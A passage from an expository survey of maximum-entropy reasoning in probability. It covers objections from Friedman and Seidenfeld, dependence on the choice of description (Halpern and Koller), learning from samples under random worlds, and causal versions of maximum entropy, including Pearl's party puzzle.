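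Tribus and Motroni soon replied, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, that the result shows the method is consistent with Bayes' rule. In their view, "the expected value is the plain average" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" lead to the same probabilities because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that the two statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts maximum entropy, and whether to accept it was the point in dispute. Someone who makes the first statement knows the average, while someone who makes the second does not. Their reply also doesn't address the original problem, which is that the probability of a level in the middle can go down but never up. To a Bayesian, this means that the probability was too high to begin with.

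Gage and Hestenes argued that a reasoner with uniform probabilities knows the expected energy, because it follows from those probabilities. Friedman agreed that the reasoner expects the plain average of the energy levels, but denied that they are certain this estimate is correct. If they were, it is hard to see how any evidence could change it. Friedman suspected that the mistake came from misapplying the law of large numbers. Over a long series of independent trials with uniform probabilities, the average energy settles near the plain average. But someone unsure of the probabilities should not treat the trials as independent, since a long run that favours a few levels would be good reason to expect those levels again.

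Friedman also shows that replacing the exact figure with a range does not help. The answer is then the point in the range nearest to uniform, so the probability of Blue still never falls. Judy would treat "between 0.7 and 0.8" as 0.7, for example, which puts Blue at 0.521. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) rejected a further defence of Jaynes by Hobson and extended the original criticism.

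### Constraints that are not events

Jaynes, Skyrms and others gave a more fundamental reply. The objection requires a probability for each constraint that the reasoner might learn. But Judy's atoms describe only where she is, so the message, like the bird rule, is not an event in her space. It has no prior probability, so there is no average of her later beliefs to compare with her present belief.

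Caticha gives a similar account, in which information is whatever moves a rational person from one state of belief to another, and "The constraints are the information." A constraint need not be true as long as the reasoner accepts it, although a rational reasoner will use judgement before doing so. Caticha adds a principle of minimal updating, under which beliefs change only as far as the new information requires. The method still changes the probability of Blue, because it measures change by total relative entropy and not by how many beliefs stay the same. The everyday meaning of the principle seems to favour the audiences, though, since it would have Judy update only those aspects of her beliefs for which she has new evidence.

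The reply is correct about the four atoms, but people can often anticipate a constraint. Judy may know that headquarters is about to give her odds, and a doctor who orders a study knows that it will report a percentage. Once the reasoner has opinions about what the figure will be, the figure is an event in a larger space, and the bookmaker can exploit the reasoner's updates. Defenders of the rule can either limit it to constraints that the reasoner had no prior opinion about, which excludes most planned inquiry, or apply it everywhere and give up the requirement that present beliefs anticipate later ones. The second option is less of a loss for someone who, like Paris, sees maximum entropy as a way of reasoning from a fixed body of knowledge than for someone who wants a rule for learning.

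### Turning data into constraints

Evidence is seldom already a constraint on probabilities. When a laboratory reports measurements, someone has to decide which probability functions they permit. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls this step the constraint rule. The usual rule sets the expected value of a quantity equal to its observed average. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and examines several other rules, which can lead to very different probabilities.

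The choice of rule can matter. Suppose the rolls of a three-sided die averaged 2.5. The usual rule sets the expected value to 2.5, however many rolls there were. A more cautious rule requires only that the expected value lie within two standard errors of 2.5, where the standard error is the typical distance between a fair die's average over that many rolls and 2.

| Number of rolls | Probability of a 3, usual rule | Probability of a 3, cautious rule |
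|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0.616 | 0.516 |
| 10,000 | 0.616 | 0.606 |

Both columns apply maximum entropy in the same way and differ only in its inputs. After four rolls, the cautious rule still treats the die as fair, which is close to what most people would think, whereas the usual rule nearly doubles the probability of a 3. Friedman's argument about ranges still applies to the cautious rule, because the probability of a 2 still never rises above 1/3.

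According to Uffink, whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on the rule chosen for turning information into constraints. That seems right, and it applies to Judy's case too. Van Fraassen agrees with Grove and Halpern on the words of the message, but they disagree about whether to treat those words as a constraint on Judy's beliefs. Grove and Halpern cite Uffink for the view that doing so, though common, is difficult to justify.

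Kostecki (2012), in *On principles of inductive inference*, treats Bayes' rule as a special case of relative-entropy updating and proposes the latter as a candidate for the general rule of inference. Kostecki concedes, however, that nobody has justified the usual ways of linking constraints to evidence, and proposes that a scientific community settle the link by convention, as part of its shared understanding of what counts as an experiment of a given type. Researchers who follow the same conventions will then draw the same conclusions from the same measurements, but a community with different conventions could draw others without making a logical error.

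## Checking whether the choice of description changes the answer

The choice of basic propositions can change the maximum-entropy answer even when it seems to add no information. Halpern and Koller give the example of an object we know nothing about. If "colourful" is the only basic proposition, there are two atoms, and maximum entropy makes them equally probable, so "colourful" has a probability of 1/2. If the basic propositions are "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true, there are eight equally probable atoms. The object is colourful in seven of them, so the probability is 7/8.

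In another of their examples, we know that half of all birds fly. With the basic propositions "bird" and "fly", the uniform function over the four atoms satisfies this constraint, so "bird" has probability 1/2. But we could just as well use "bird" and "flying bird", with the added constraint that every flying bird is a bird. That leaves three atoms: flying birds, other birds and everything else. The uniform function over these also makes half of all birds fly, but now "bird" has probability 2/3.

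| What we know | Query | Basic terms | Answer | Other basic terms | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | colourful | colourful | 1/2 | red, blue, green | 7/8 |
| Half of birds fly | bird | bird, fly | 1/2 | bird, flying bird | 2/3 |
| 80% of birds fly | bird | bird, fly | 0.452 | bird, flying bird | 0.623 |
| Life on Mars has probability at most 0.9 | life on Mars | life | 1/2 | plant life, animal life | 3/4 |

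The Mars example is from Jaeger. In the hospital example, the probability of jaundice is 0.623, the same as for birds. The two examples have the same structure, with hepatitis in place of "flying bird".

Random worlds gives the same bird figures. Bacchus and colleagues find that the degree of belief that Opus, an individual about whom nothing is known, is a bird is 1/2 with one pair of terms and 2/3 with the other. The degree of belief that something is white falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if we add "red" and "blue" to the language and state that everything that isn't white is exactly one of these. Rewording a knowledge base within one set of terms never changes the degree of belief.

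The degree of belief that Tweety, a known bird, can fly is 0.5 with either pair of terms. Bacchus and colleagues suggest that the answer about Opus varies because the knowledge base contains too little information to justify any single value. A practical check is therefore to redo the calculation in a second reasonable vocabulary. A figure that comes from counting alternatives may change, but one fixed by the constraints, such as the share of birds that fly, will not.

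Maximum entropy is still language invariant. Adding the unrelated proposition "it is raining" splits every atom in two, so each original proposition keeps its share of the atoms. But replacing "colourful" with three colour terms splits the colourful atom into seven and leaves the colourless one whole. Halpern and Koller show that maximum entropy gives the same answers whenever a redescription splits every atom into the same number of parts. Representation independence would require the same answers after uneven splits as well.

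### Seidenfeld's die

Seidenfeld's die is the best-known version of the objection. If we know only that exactly one of the six faces will land uppermost, maximum entropy gives each face 1/6. Seidenfeld then describes the same throw by the number on top and whether it is less than, equal to or greater than the total of the one or two side faces an onlooker can see. This description has 14 possible outcomes. A 1 on top is always less than the total, so it occurs in only one of these, whereas a 6 occurs in three. If we know only that exactly one of the 14 outcomes will occur, maximum entropy gives each 1/14, so a 1 on top has probability 1/14 and a 6 has 3/14.

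In *What You See Is What You Get*, Paris replies that the second knowledge base does not express everything we know, since it lists 14 exclusive possibilities and contains nothing about a die. He imagines throwing a 14-sided polyhedron with numbered faces. The same 14 constraints describe this throw well, and 1/14 is the common-sense probability for face 1. If we sort the 14 faces into six groups, with face 1 alone in its group, we get Seidenfeld's original six-way knowledge base and a probability of 1/6 for face 1, which is now absurd. In both cases, the answer looks absurd because the critic judges it using knowledge that was left out of the knowledge base.

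This is a good reply for the die, where anyone can see that the 14 views leave out the fact that the six faces are alike. It is less clear how to add this fact to the knowledge base. As a linear constraint, it would set their probabilities equal, which is already the answer. Paris suggests instead that anyone who thinks comparisons between the scores are relevant should also include the corresponding comparisons for every other way of numbering the faces. The enlarged knowledge base treats all six faces alike, so the answer returns to 1/6. But the reasoner has to decide that the actual numbering is no more relevant than any other, because maximum entropy doesn't settle that.

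The reply works less well for colours or life on Mars, because nobody can point to a missing fact that makes 1/2 absurd and 7/8 sensible, or the reverse. Paris admits he has no precise rule for relevance, but takes comfort that other people tend to share our view of what is relevant. He says that someone who really thought the 14 views captured everything relevant to the die should answer 1/14 and not blame the method. This position is consistent, but it gives two people who disagree about relevance no way to settle their disagreement.

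Williamson offers a more positive defence, arguing that languages evolve to represent the world and reason about it efficiently, so their terms are implicit evidence about the world and answers can reasonably depend on them. This argument has some force for a language that many people have used for a long time, but very little for propositions that a programmer has just chosen. Even in an established language, the number of terms often reflects what people need to tell apart. For example, astronomers have many words for kinds of star and few for kinds of empty space, although most of space is empty.

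Halpern and Koller are sympathetic to the idea that the choice of terms encodes a bias, but they raise a difficulty. In their example, one agent has sensors for temperature and motion, another has sensors for colour and distance, and neither has observed anything yet. Both can talk about the distance to a certain tree. If their vocabularies come from their sensors, they may reach different conclusions about that distance. If they then swapped sensors, they would have to swap conclusions too, still without having observed anything.

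### What a method that ignores description would look like

Before Halpern and Koller, critics had mostly offered examples like these without asking whether any other method avoids the same problem. Halpern and Koller consider every procedure that selects some or all of the probability functions fitting the knowledge base and concludes whatever is true of all the selected functions. Maximum entropy selects one function, logical entailment selects all of them, and methods that answer with a range fall in between.

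They call a procedure robust if its conclusions about a subject never change when the reasoner adds a constraint that links the subject to new terms without ruling out any probability function on the subject itself. For example, defining metres in terms of feet leaves every opinion about distances in feet open. They proved, under mild conditions, that every robust procedure is essentially entailment. If it concludes that a probability lies strictly between two bounds, the knowledge base already entails that the probability lies between those bounds or equals one of them.

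A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a procedure, given no information, assigns a statement a probability above 0.4, as maximum entropy does. Take three such statements and add the constraint that at most one of them is true. Each statement on its own can still have any probability from 0 to 1, so a robust procedure must keep all three above 0.4. Their probabilities would sum to more than 1.2, which is impossible for mutually exclusive statements. The general proof links several copies of an arbitrary knowledge base in a similar way.

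Robustness is too strong a requirement. Adding the constraint lowers each of the three maximum-entropy probabilities from 1/2 to 1/4, which seems reasonable. Someone who learns that three horses are running in the same race should think each less likely to win than if they were running in separate races.

Representation independence is a weaker requirement. Halpern and Koller define redescription as translating each statement in one vocabulary into a statement in another, such as "colourful" into "red or blue or green", in a way that preserves "not" and "or". They consider only faithful translations, which never add information. Translating both p and q as r would be unfaithful, because it would make p and q equivalent. A procedure is representation independent if, for every faithful translation, it draws a conclusion from a knowledge base exactly when it draws the translated conclusion from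 the translated knowledge base.

They proved that when a knowledge base contains only certainties, a representation-independent procedure can conclude only that a statement has probability 1, that it has probability 0, or that its probability lies somewhere between. The argument resembles the one against atomicity, Paris's version of this requirement, but it also covers procedures that answer with ranges instead of single probabilities. If a procedure concluded that "colourful" has a probability above 0.1, we could translate "colourful" into any one of ten mutually exclusive colours. Representation independence would then give each colour a probability above 0.1, and the total would exceed 1.

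Some representation-independent procedures go beyond entailment. One, which nobody would want to use, concludes that a statement has probability at least 1/3 whenever the knowledge base consists of a single constraint that its probability is at least 1/4, and otherwise follows entailment. Halpern and Koller originally claimed a stronger result, that representation independence and a minimal irrelevance requirement together rule out such procedures, but Jaeger showed that this claim was wrong.

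Their other theorem, which matters more for commonsense reasoning, is that no representation-independent procedure can assume by default that unrelated statements are independent. To see why, suppose we know only that p has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and let q be unrelated to p. If the two are independent, the probability that they agree (both true or both false) is at least 1/3, whatever the probability of q. Now choose a richer vocabulary that divides the cases where p is true into kinds 1 to 4, and does the same for the cases where p is false. The knowledge base mentions only p, so we can translate "p and q agree" as any one of the four kinds without affecting the translated knowledge base. Each kind would then need a probability of at least 1/3, which is impossible because the four probabilities sum to 1.

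The choice of description affects the yellow bird's 0.7 probability of flying, which relies on colour and flight being independent. Suppose a birdwatcher has three terms for yellow birds that fly ("canary", "goldfinch" and "weaver") but only one for yellow birds that don't. Counting birds that aren't yellow, there are then four kinds of flying bird and two kinds of flightless bird. Maximum entropy still gives flying birds a 70% share, but it splits that share equally among the four kinds, so yellow fliers make up 52.5% of birds and yellow non-fliers 15%. The probability that a yellow bird flies rises to 0.78. Any method that ignores irrelevant colours by default will change its answers under some redescriptions.

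### Allowing only reasonable redescriptions

Halpern and Koller respond by requiring a method to give the same answer under only some redescriptions. We may want the same answer after replacing "colourful" with "red or blue or green", but we have no reason to demand it after replacing "red" with "sparrow".

Their construction starts with a prior for each vocabulary and updates it on the knowledge base by the relative-entropy rule. If the priors for two vocabularies agree on every statement that both can express, the updated functions also agree on those statements for any knowledge base that uses only what the vocabularies share. As with Jeffrey's rule, the constraints do not concern how probability is divided within each case that the shared vocabulary distinguishes, so updating leaves the proportions within each case unchanged.

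In the bird example, a uniform prior over the four atoms built from "bird" and "fly" corresponds, in the second vocabulary, to a prior of 1/4 for flying birds, 1/4 for other birds and 1/2 for everything else. Updating either prior on the 80% rule gives "bird" a probability of 0.452. Maximum entropy gave 0.623 in the second vocabulary only because it started again from a uniform prior there, so its dependence on the description comes entirely from the uniform prior.

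Halpern and Koller use a set of priors instead of a single one. They divide the vocabulary into topics, such as colours and birds, and start from all the priors that make different topics independent. The procedure therefore assumes independence between topics by default, and its answers do not change under any faithful redescription that stays within each topic. If "bird" and "fly" form one topic and "yellow" another, a yellow bird is as likely to fly as any other bird, and the birdwatcher's mixed terms are not allowed. However, the procedure adds no assumptions within a topic. From "at least 70% of birds fly", it gives the yellow bird a probability of flying between 0.7 and 1, and in the running example it gives p a range from 0 to 0.3. Someone also has to choose the topics.

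### Letting the constraints choose the description

Grünwald and Jaeger look for the right level of description in the constraints themselves.

Grünwald starts from a measure, which weights each outcome by the number of alternatives it counts as. Suppose one person distinguishes the outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and another sees only "1" and "2 or 3". Without constraints, maximum entropy gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 for the first person and 1/2 for the second. If the second person counts "2 or 3" as two alternatives, they also get 1/3. In the gambling version of the loss game, changing the description changes the tickets on sale, and a matching measure adjusts the odds so that the game stays the same. With a fixed measure, maximum entropy is therefore representation independent for every question that both descriptions can express. Sometimes the measure is obvious, as with the six faces of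 a die.

Grünwald calls a use of the maximum-entropy function correct if every probability function that fits the constraints would give the same answer. He calls it well-defined if the answer is the same for all the measures that the reasoner considers possible, and ill-defined otherwise. If the reasoner rules out no measure, only the correct uses are well-defined.

Each constraint gives the average of some quantity. Grünwald proposes giving one unit of weight to each combination of values these quantities can take, shared among all outcomes with those values. The answers then don't depend on the description, as long as we ask only about things those values determine. Grünwald thinks we should not use maximum entropy at all for other questions.

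For the rule that half of birds fly, the quantity is 0.5 for a flying bird, −0.5 for a flightless bird and 0 for anything else. These three values get equal weight, so "bird" has probability 2/3 whichever terms we use. The proposal doesn't determine a probability for "fly", because the value 0 covers both non-birds that fly and non-birds that don't.

Jaeger's construction is similar. It finds the coarsest division of the atoms that can still express the knowledge base, applies maximum entropy to that division, and leaves open how probability is spread inside each part. For life on Mars, the division is between life and no life, so the probability of life is 1/2 whether the vocabulary contains "life" or "plant life" and "animal life". The probability of plant life can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Jaeger shows that if the constraints are linear, a computer can find the division in time polynomial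 in the number of atoms and constraints. The bird rule again yields 2/3, or 0.623 if 80% of birds fly. Under both proposals, the answers no longer depend on the choice of terms, but they are no better as estimates of how common birds are.

The modified method keeps the principles of relativisation and irrelevant information, along with a weak form of independence. It loses obstinacy, and it no longer gives a single probability for every question. This second loss is unavoidable, given Paris's result on atomicity. The method also loses continuity. If we require the probability of life on Mars to be at most 0.9999, the method sets it to 1/2. If we drop this almost empty constraint, it gives the whole range from 0 to 1. Jaeger partly defends the jump by arguing that a constraint introduces a concept into the problem, whatever number it contains.

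Under that defence, the answer again depends on the choice of description. Suppose we replace the constraint on life with two constraints, that plant life and animal life each have probability at most 0.9999. The coarsest division now has four parts, and the probability of life is 3/4. So two people who agree that they know practically nothing can get different answers by writing down different constraints that rule out almost nothing. Irrelevant properties cause a similar problem. If 90% of birds fly and the knowledge base doesn't mention redness, the modified method gives no informative answer about red birds, which was the original complaint about entailment. Adding the constraint that at most 99.99% of things are red changes the answer to 0.9.

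### Whether choosing a prior avoids the problem

A Bayesian who already has a prior avoids part of the difficulty, because conditioning on two descriptions of the same event gives the same result. Halpern and Koller point out that someone with definite beliefs about where an object is will write the same beliefs differently in Cartesian coordinates (distances along two axes) and polar coordinates (a distance from the centre and an angle).

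The problem returns when the prior is meant to express ignorance. Suppose an object lies somewhere on a disc. If the prior is uniform over the area, the probability that the object is within half a radius of the centre is 1/4. If the prior is uniform over the distance from the centre, the probability is 1/2. Random worlds also uses a uniform prior, so its answers depend on the choice of terms for the same reason.

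Statisticians often deal with this by choosing a prior that stays the same under certain transformations, such as rotating or shifting an image. Sometimes the transformations determine the prior uniquely, but the reasoner still has to choose the transformations. Halpern and Koller regard this as close to their own remedy, which also allows sets of priors. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a set of Dirichlet priors for counts of observations in categories, and Halpern and Koller report that it is representation independent in that setting. For the reason given above, such a set can give only a probability range of 0 to 1 before any data arrive.

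Data reduce the dependence on description. Suppose one reasoner sorts objects into colourful and colourless, another sorts them into red, blue, green and colourless, and each puts an even prior over the possible frequencies:

| Objects observed | Colourful among them | Next is colourful, two categories | Next is colourful, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.357 |
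| 1,000 | 200 | 0.201 | 0.202 |

The second reasoner can remove the gap by giving each of the three colours a Dirichlet parameter of 1/3 instead of 1, which makes the two priors agree about "colourful". But the reasoner must first decide to treat "colourful" and "not colourful" evenly, which is the same decision a maximum-entropy reasoner makes in choosing the basic terms. Maximum-entropy reasoners also agree once a constraint fixes the probability of "colourful", though they need a source for that figure.

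## Putting in what is known about samples and causes

Nobody has examined every bird, so the percentages in a knowledge base usually come from samples. As Bacchus and colleagues describe it, someone inspects a sample, finds that about 90% of the birds in it fly, takes the sample to be typical, and writes down that 90% of all birds fly. Random worlds does not justify this generalization from the sample to all birds if we represent the sample in the obvious way.

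### A sample that changes nothing

The obvious way to represent a sample, adding a property "sampled" and stating that about 90% of sampled birds fly, still leaves an unsampled bird with a 1/2 probability of flying. The statistic restricts only the sampled birds, and each way they can meet it is compatible with every pattern of flight among the rest, so the two groups are unrelated in the count.

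The answer is odder still for Tweety, a bird who may or may not be in the sample. The knowledge base does not include the sample's size, so the method infers that too. Each sampled bird counts as e^H(0.9) = 1.38 alternatives and each unsampled bird as 2, so the inferred share of birds in the sample is 1.38 / (1.38 + 2) = 41%. Tweety's probability of flying is then 0.41 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.5 = 0.66. If we add that the sample contains 1% of birds, this probability falls to 0.504.

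Bacchus and colleagues explain that random worlds does not treat the sampled birds as a random sample. The prior also prevents learning from them. Equal weights on worlds amount to a fair coin flip for each bird, so the probability of nine or more fliers in a sample of ten is about 1%, and the probability of 900 or more in 1,000 is below 1 in 10^160. A reasoner with this prior accepts even the second result as a coincidence and still gives the next bird a 1/2 chance of flying, as it would after any other sample.

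*A Logic for Default Reasoning About Probabilities* (Jaeger, 1994) avoids the unwarranted 1/2 by keeping statistical statements separate from degrees of belief and making no default assumptions about the statistics. Given only the rate among sampled birds, its logic allows any probability from 0 to 1 for an unsampled bird. This range reflects the lack of information better than 1/2 does, but it doesn't help someone who has to make a prediction.

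### Carnap's two measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared two ways of weighting worlds in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). One gives every world the same weight. The other gives the same weight to every possible number of fliers, then splits that weight equally among the worlds with that number.

Suppose we watch ten birds, nine of them fly, and we want the probability that an eleventh will. Only two worlds fit these observations, one in which the eleventh bird flies and one in which it does not. If all worlds have equal weight, each has weight 1/2,048, so the probability is 1/2.

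With equal weights on counts, each of the 12 possible numbers of fliers among 11 birds, from 0 to 11, has weight 1/12. Ten fliers can occur in 11 arrangements, so the world in which the eleventh bird flies has weight 1/132. Nine fliers can occur in 55 arrangements, so the world in which it doesn't fly has weight 1/660. The odds that it flies are therefore 5 to 1, a probability of 10/12, or 0.833.

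According to Bacchus and colleagues, Carnap apparently lost enthusiasm for weighting worlds equally because that weighting rules out this kind of learning. He later put both measures into one family, which makes the same predictions as Dirichlet priors with equal parameters. If both parameters are 1, the predicted probability is 10/12. As the parameters grow, it approaches 1/2, and as they shrink to 0, it approaches the sample frequency, 9/10.

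### Why the size of the sample matters

A reasoner who writes "the probability of flying, given that it is a bird, is 0.9" into the knowledge base takes the sample frequency at face value. Maximum entropy then gives the next bird a 0.9 probability of flying, whether the sample was 9 birds in 10 or 900 in 1,000, because the constraint records the ratio but not the sample size.

A prior over frequencies takes the sample size into account. Each possible frequency f starts with some weight, and conditioning multiplies that weight by f^s(1 − f)^(n − s), the probability of the observed sequence given f. With few observations, this factor varies gently with f, so many frequencies stay plausible, but with many observations it has a sharp peak. The table uses a flat prior, which makes the same predictions as Carnap's equal weights on counts.

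| Birds seen to fly | Sample frequency as a constraint | Next bird flies, flat prior | Range containing the frequency with 95% probability | Next bird flies, after ten more birds of which five fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 0.682 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.895 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.727 |

Discarding the sample size matters little for predicting only the next bird, but it matters much more when new evidence arrives. If ten more birds are seen and five of them fly, someone who had seen ten birds before should revise their estimate a lot, while someone who had seen a thousand should barely change it. A reasoner who has stored only "0.9" cannot tell which of the two they are. The last row is the worst case, because a constraint of 1 permanently rules out flightless birds after only ten sightings.

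Allowing a margin of two standard errors, as with the three-sided die, restores some of the lost information. Maximum entropy then gives 0.71 for a sample of ten birds and 0.88 for a sample of a thousand.

We could also keep random worlds and add the assumption that sampled and unsampled birds fly at about the same rate. The probability that an unsampled bird flies is then 0.9. But this assumption is too strong, since a population in which 80% fly could easily produce nine fliers in a sample of ten. The sample size again has no effect on the result.

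Bacchus and colleagues suggest a weaker addition, a statement about the reasoner's own confidence. For example, the knowledge base might include the statement that the reasoner is at least 90% sure that about 90% of birds fly. The remaining 10% of the probability stays on worlds in which about half of them fly, so the probability that the next bird flies is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Later evidence can still show that the sample was biased, which would be impossible if the statistic were a fixed part of the knowledge base. The approach also avoids the need for a threshold, unlike the philosopher Henry Kyburg's proposal to accept a statement as knowledge once belief in it is strong enough. The reasoner still has to supply the 90% confidence, which ought to depend on the sample's size.

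### Random propensities and the tall giraffes

Random propensities, a variant of random worlds by the same researchers, uses a prior that allows learning from samples. Each property has an unknown rate, its propensity, which is initially equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Given the rates, each individual has or lacks each property independently. Seeing a bird fly is therefore evidence that the rate of flying is high, which raises the probability that other birds fly. Bacchus and colleagues report that the method keeps many of the attractive features of random worlds, including direct inference, the preference for specific classes and the neglect of irrelevant facts.

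With this prior, a reasoner learns too readily. From "all giraffes are tall", the reasoner concludes that almost everything is tall. Let g be the rate of being a giraffe and t the rate of being tall. The statement requires that no animal be a short giraffe, which has probability (1 − g(1 − t))^N in a population of N. When N is large, this is negligible unless g(1 − t) is close to zero. The prior treats g and 1 − t alike, and both shrink to zero as N grows, so the reasoner concludes that both giraffes and short animals are rare. The convergence is slow. The probability that an animal of unknown kind is tall is 0.87 in a population of 1,000 and 0.93 in a population of a million.

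Random worlds has the opposite fault of never treating a subset as a sample of the whole. It gives an animal that is not a giraffe a 1/2 probability of being tall, whatever proportion of giraffes are tall. Random propensities always treats a subset as a sample, because nothing in its prior connects being a giraffe with height.

Neither method includes what the reasoner knows about how the group was selected. Someone who caught birds without regard to whether they fly can give sampled and unsampled birds the same rate of flying. Giraffes need their own rate of tallness, because kinds of animal differ in height. Bacchus and colleagues observe that seeing a tall giraffe is much stronger evidence about other giraffes than about animals in general, perhaps because we suspect a common genetic cause, and that a good representation should reflect this. A Bayesian can represent it by giving each species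 its own rate and assuming that these rates cluster around an unknown average, but must also decide how tightly they cluster. Bacchus and colleagues left open how to do this with random worlds.

### An effect that changes its causes

Conditional probabilities also don't specify which event causes which. Suppose a rash has probability 1/2 in patients who take both drug A and drug B, and never occurs in anyone else. These conditions exclude three of the eight atoms, those in which a patient has the rash without taking both drugs. The uniform function over the other five satisfies the conditions, so it is the maximum-entropy function.

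| Drugs taken | Atoms | Maximum entropy | Entropy maximised in causal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | rash, no rash | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| A only | no rash | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| B only | no rash | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| neither | no rash | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| *Probability of A* | | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| *Probability of B, given A* | | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| *Probability of B, given not A* | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before we add information about the rash, maximum entropy gives each drug probability 1/2 and makes the two independent. Afterwards, each has probability 3/5, and a patient who takes one is more likely to take the other. The probabilities change even though the information is only about what happens to patients later, not about what doctors prescribe.

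As with the rule about birds, the combination with more possible outcomes gets more weight. If the rash always followed the two drugs, that combination would have only one outcome, and the drugs would stay independent, each with probability 1/2. If it followed in 90% of cases, A would have probability 0.544. So the inferred popularity of the drugs depends on how predictable their side effect is, which is absurd.

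Adding the missing prescription rates does not fully fix this. If half of all patients take A and half take B, maximum entropy gives a probability of 0.293 for taking both, so a patient who takes A has a 0.586 probability of taking B. The knowledge base now contains every number in a Bayesian network for the example. Such a network consists of arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The network would make the drugs independent because no arrow connects them, but maximum entropy uses only the numbers, so the drugs remain dependent.

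Lukasiewicz proved that the loss is harmless when no variable has more than one direct cause, because the maximum-entropy function for the network's numbers is then the network's own function. When two causes share an effect, the two functions can differ even with a full set of numbers.

### Pearl's puzzle

Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, made this a standard criticism of maximum entropy in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). One version became known as Pearl's puzzle, although Norman Dalkey discovered the example. Janzing retells it in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021).

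Three people, A, B and C, are invited to a party. A and B decide independently. C will phone the host first and stay home if both A and B are coming. This excludes only one of the eight possible combinations of who comes, the one in which all three do. Maximum entropy gives each of the other seven a probability of 1/7, so the probability that A comes is 3/7, or 1/3 given that B comes. Adding C's plan has lowered the probabilities for A and B from 1/2 and made their decisions dependent, even though neither of them knows about the plan.

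Hunter (1989) replied in *Causality and maximum entropy updating* that the problem comes from how the puzzle represents C's plan. A conditional probability, or a list of excluded combinations, describes which cases occur together, whereas "If A and B were both coming, C would stay at home" describes how C would respond and can be true even if A never comes. Hunter interpreted such statements using probabilities over rankings of the atoms, and proved that updating on them creates no new dependence between the causes.

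A simpler version of the idea, close to one that Janzing uses, counts C's possible policies. A policy says whether C would come in each of the four situations that A and B can create, so there are 16 policies. Combined with the four situations, they make 64 cases, all equally probable at first. The reasoner might now learn either of two things:

- C's policy is to stay at home if both others come. This excludes eight of the 16 policies in every situation. It leaves 32 cases, eight for each situation, so A and B keep their probabilities and remain independent.
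- The three were not all at the party. This excludes only the eight cases in which A and B both come and C's policy is to join them. Of the remaining 56 cases, eight have both A and B coming, so that situation has probability 1/7.

The second calculation gives exactly the maximum-entropy answer. That answer is therefore correct for someone who hears after the party that at least one of the three was missing, without hearing why, but wrong for someone who hears about C's plan. Janzing makes the same distinction between a restriction that comes from a mechanism and one from a report about a particular case.

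We can check for this error by deleting the effect and every rule that mentions it, then recomputing the probabilities of the causes. If they change, the encoding has treated a rule about the effect as evidence about its causes. Sometimes such a rule is evidence. For example, if we also know that a fifth of patients get the rash, then 2/5 of all patients must take both drugs, since the rash occurs in half of those who do and in no one else. Maximum entropy gave the same 2/5 without using the overall rash rate.

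### Maximising entropy in causal order

Hunter also remarked that, in some cases, holding the probabilities of the causes fixed while updating on the rules about the effect gives the same result. Lukasiewicz turned the remark into a general method. The reasoner lists the variables so that causes come before effects. For each variable in turn, the reasoner maximises entropy using only the statements about that variable, without changing anything computed earlier.

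In the rash example, drug A has probability 1/2, and drug B has probability 1/2 whether or not the patient takes A, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The rule about the rash then divides the 1/4 for taking both drugs into 1/8 with the rash and 1/8 without. The resulting function has an entropy of 1.56, compared with 1.61 for the uniform function over five atoms, because it includes the added knowledge about causes.

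Lukasiewicz proved that when all of a Bayesian network's probabilities are available, this procedure reproduces the network exactly, and that processing the variables in any order consistent with the arrows gives the same result. When some probabilities are known only as ranges, the procedure still respects the independences in the diagram. It also breaks the calculation into small separate problems, one for each variable and each combination of values of its direct causes. In the Mr Holmes example, the probability that a burglary sets off the alarm becomes 1/2, however reliably his daughter phones.

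Janzing gives a more extreme example, a chain in which each event can happen only if the one before it did. With ten events, plain maximum entropy gives equal probability to 11 histories, and the first event occurs in ten of them, so its probability is 10/11. Adding more events to the chain would raise it towards 1. Maximizing entropy in causal order instead gives the first event probability 1/2, however long the chain is.

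Janzing also tries to justify the order, which earlier work had defended mostly by pointing to its plausible results. Janzing assumes that one mechanism produces the cause and a separate one produces the effect from it, so a restriction on the pair divides into a restriction on each mechanism. Janzing concedes that this makes sense only if the restriction comes from mechanisms. A simple restriction that excludes nearly every possibility probably does come from them. If all the particles of a gas are in one corner of a room, for instance, a wall is a better explanation than chance.

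The procedure can fail when a statement conflicts with the diagram. Suppose the diagram has no arrow between two coins, but the knowledge base includes the statement that they always match. The first step gives the first coin a probability of 1/2 for heads, and then no independent second coin can always match it. Independent coins always match only if both always land heads or both always land tails, and there is no reason to prefer either case. Such a failure suggests that the diagram lacks an arrow or a common cause.

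The causal graph is itself an assumption. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024), which builds on the causal version of maximum entropy, starts from a hypothesised graph because an ordinary conditional distribution has no causal structure and so cannot be used to work out the effect of an intervention. The paper describes the result of a maximum-entropy calculation, causal or not, as a guess based on certain statistical properties of the data, not an estimate of the true distribution.

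## Handling defaults, quantifiers and relations

People often know that a rule has exceptions without knowing how common they are. Such a rule, like "birds typically fly," is called a default. Maximum entropy and random worlds can both use defaults if we read them as probabilities or proportions very close to 1. Other everyday knowledge is about everyone, someone, or how two individuals are related, and for some of it the two methods give different answers or no answer.

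### Rules with exceptions

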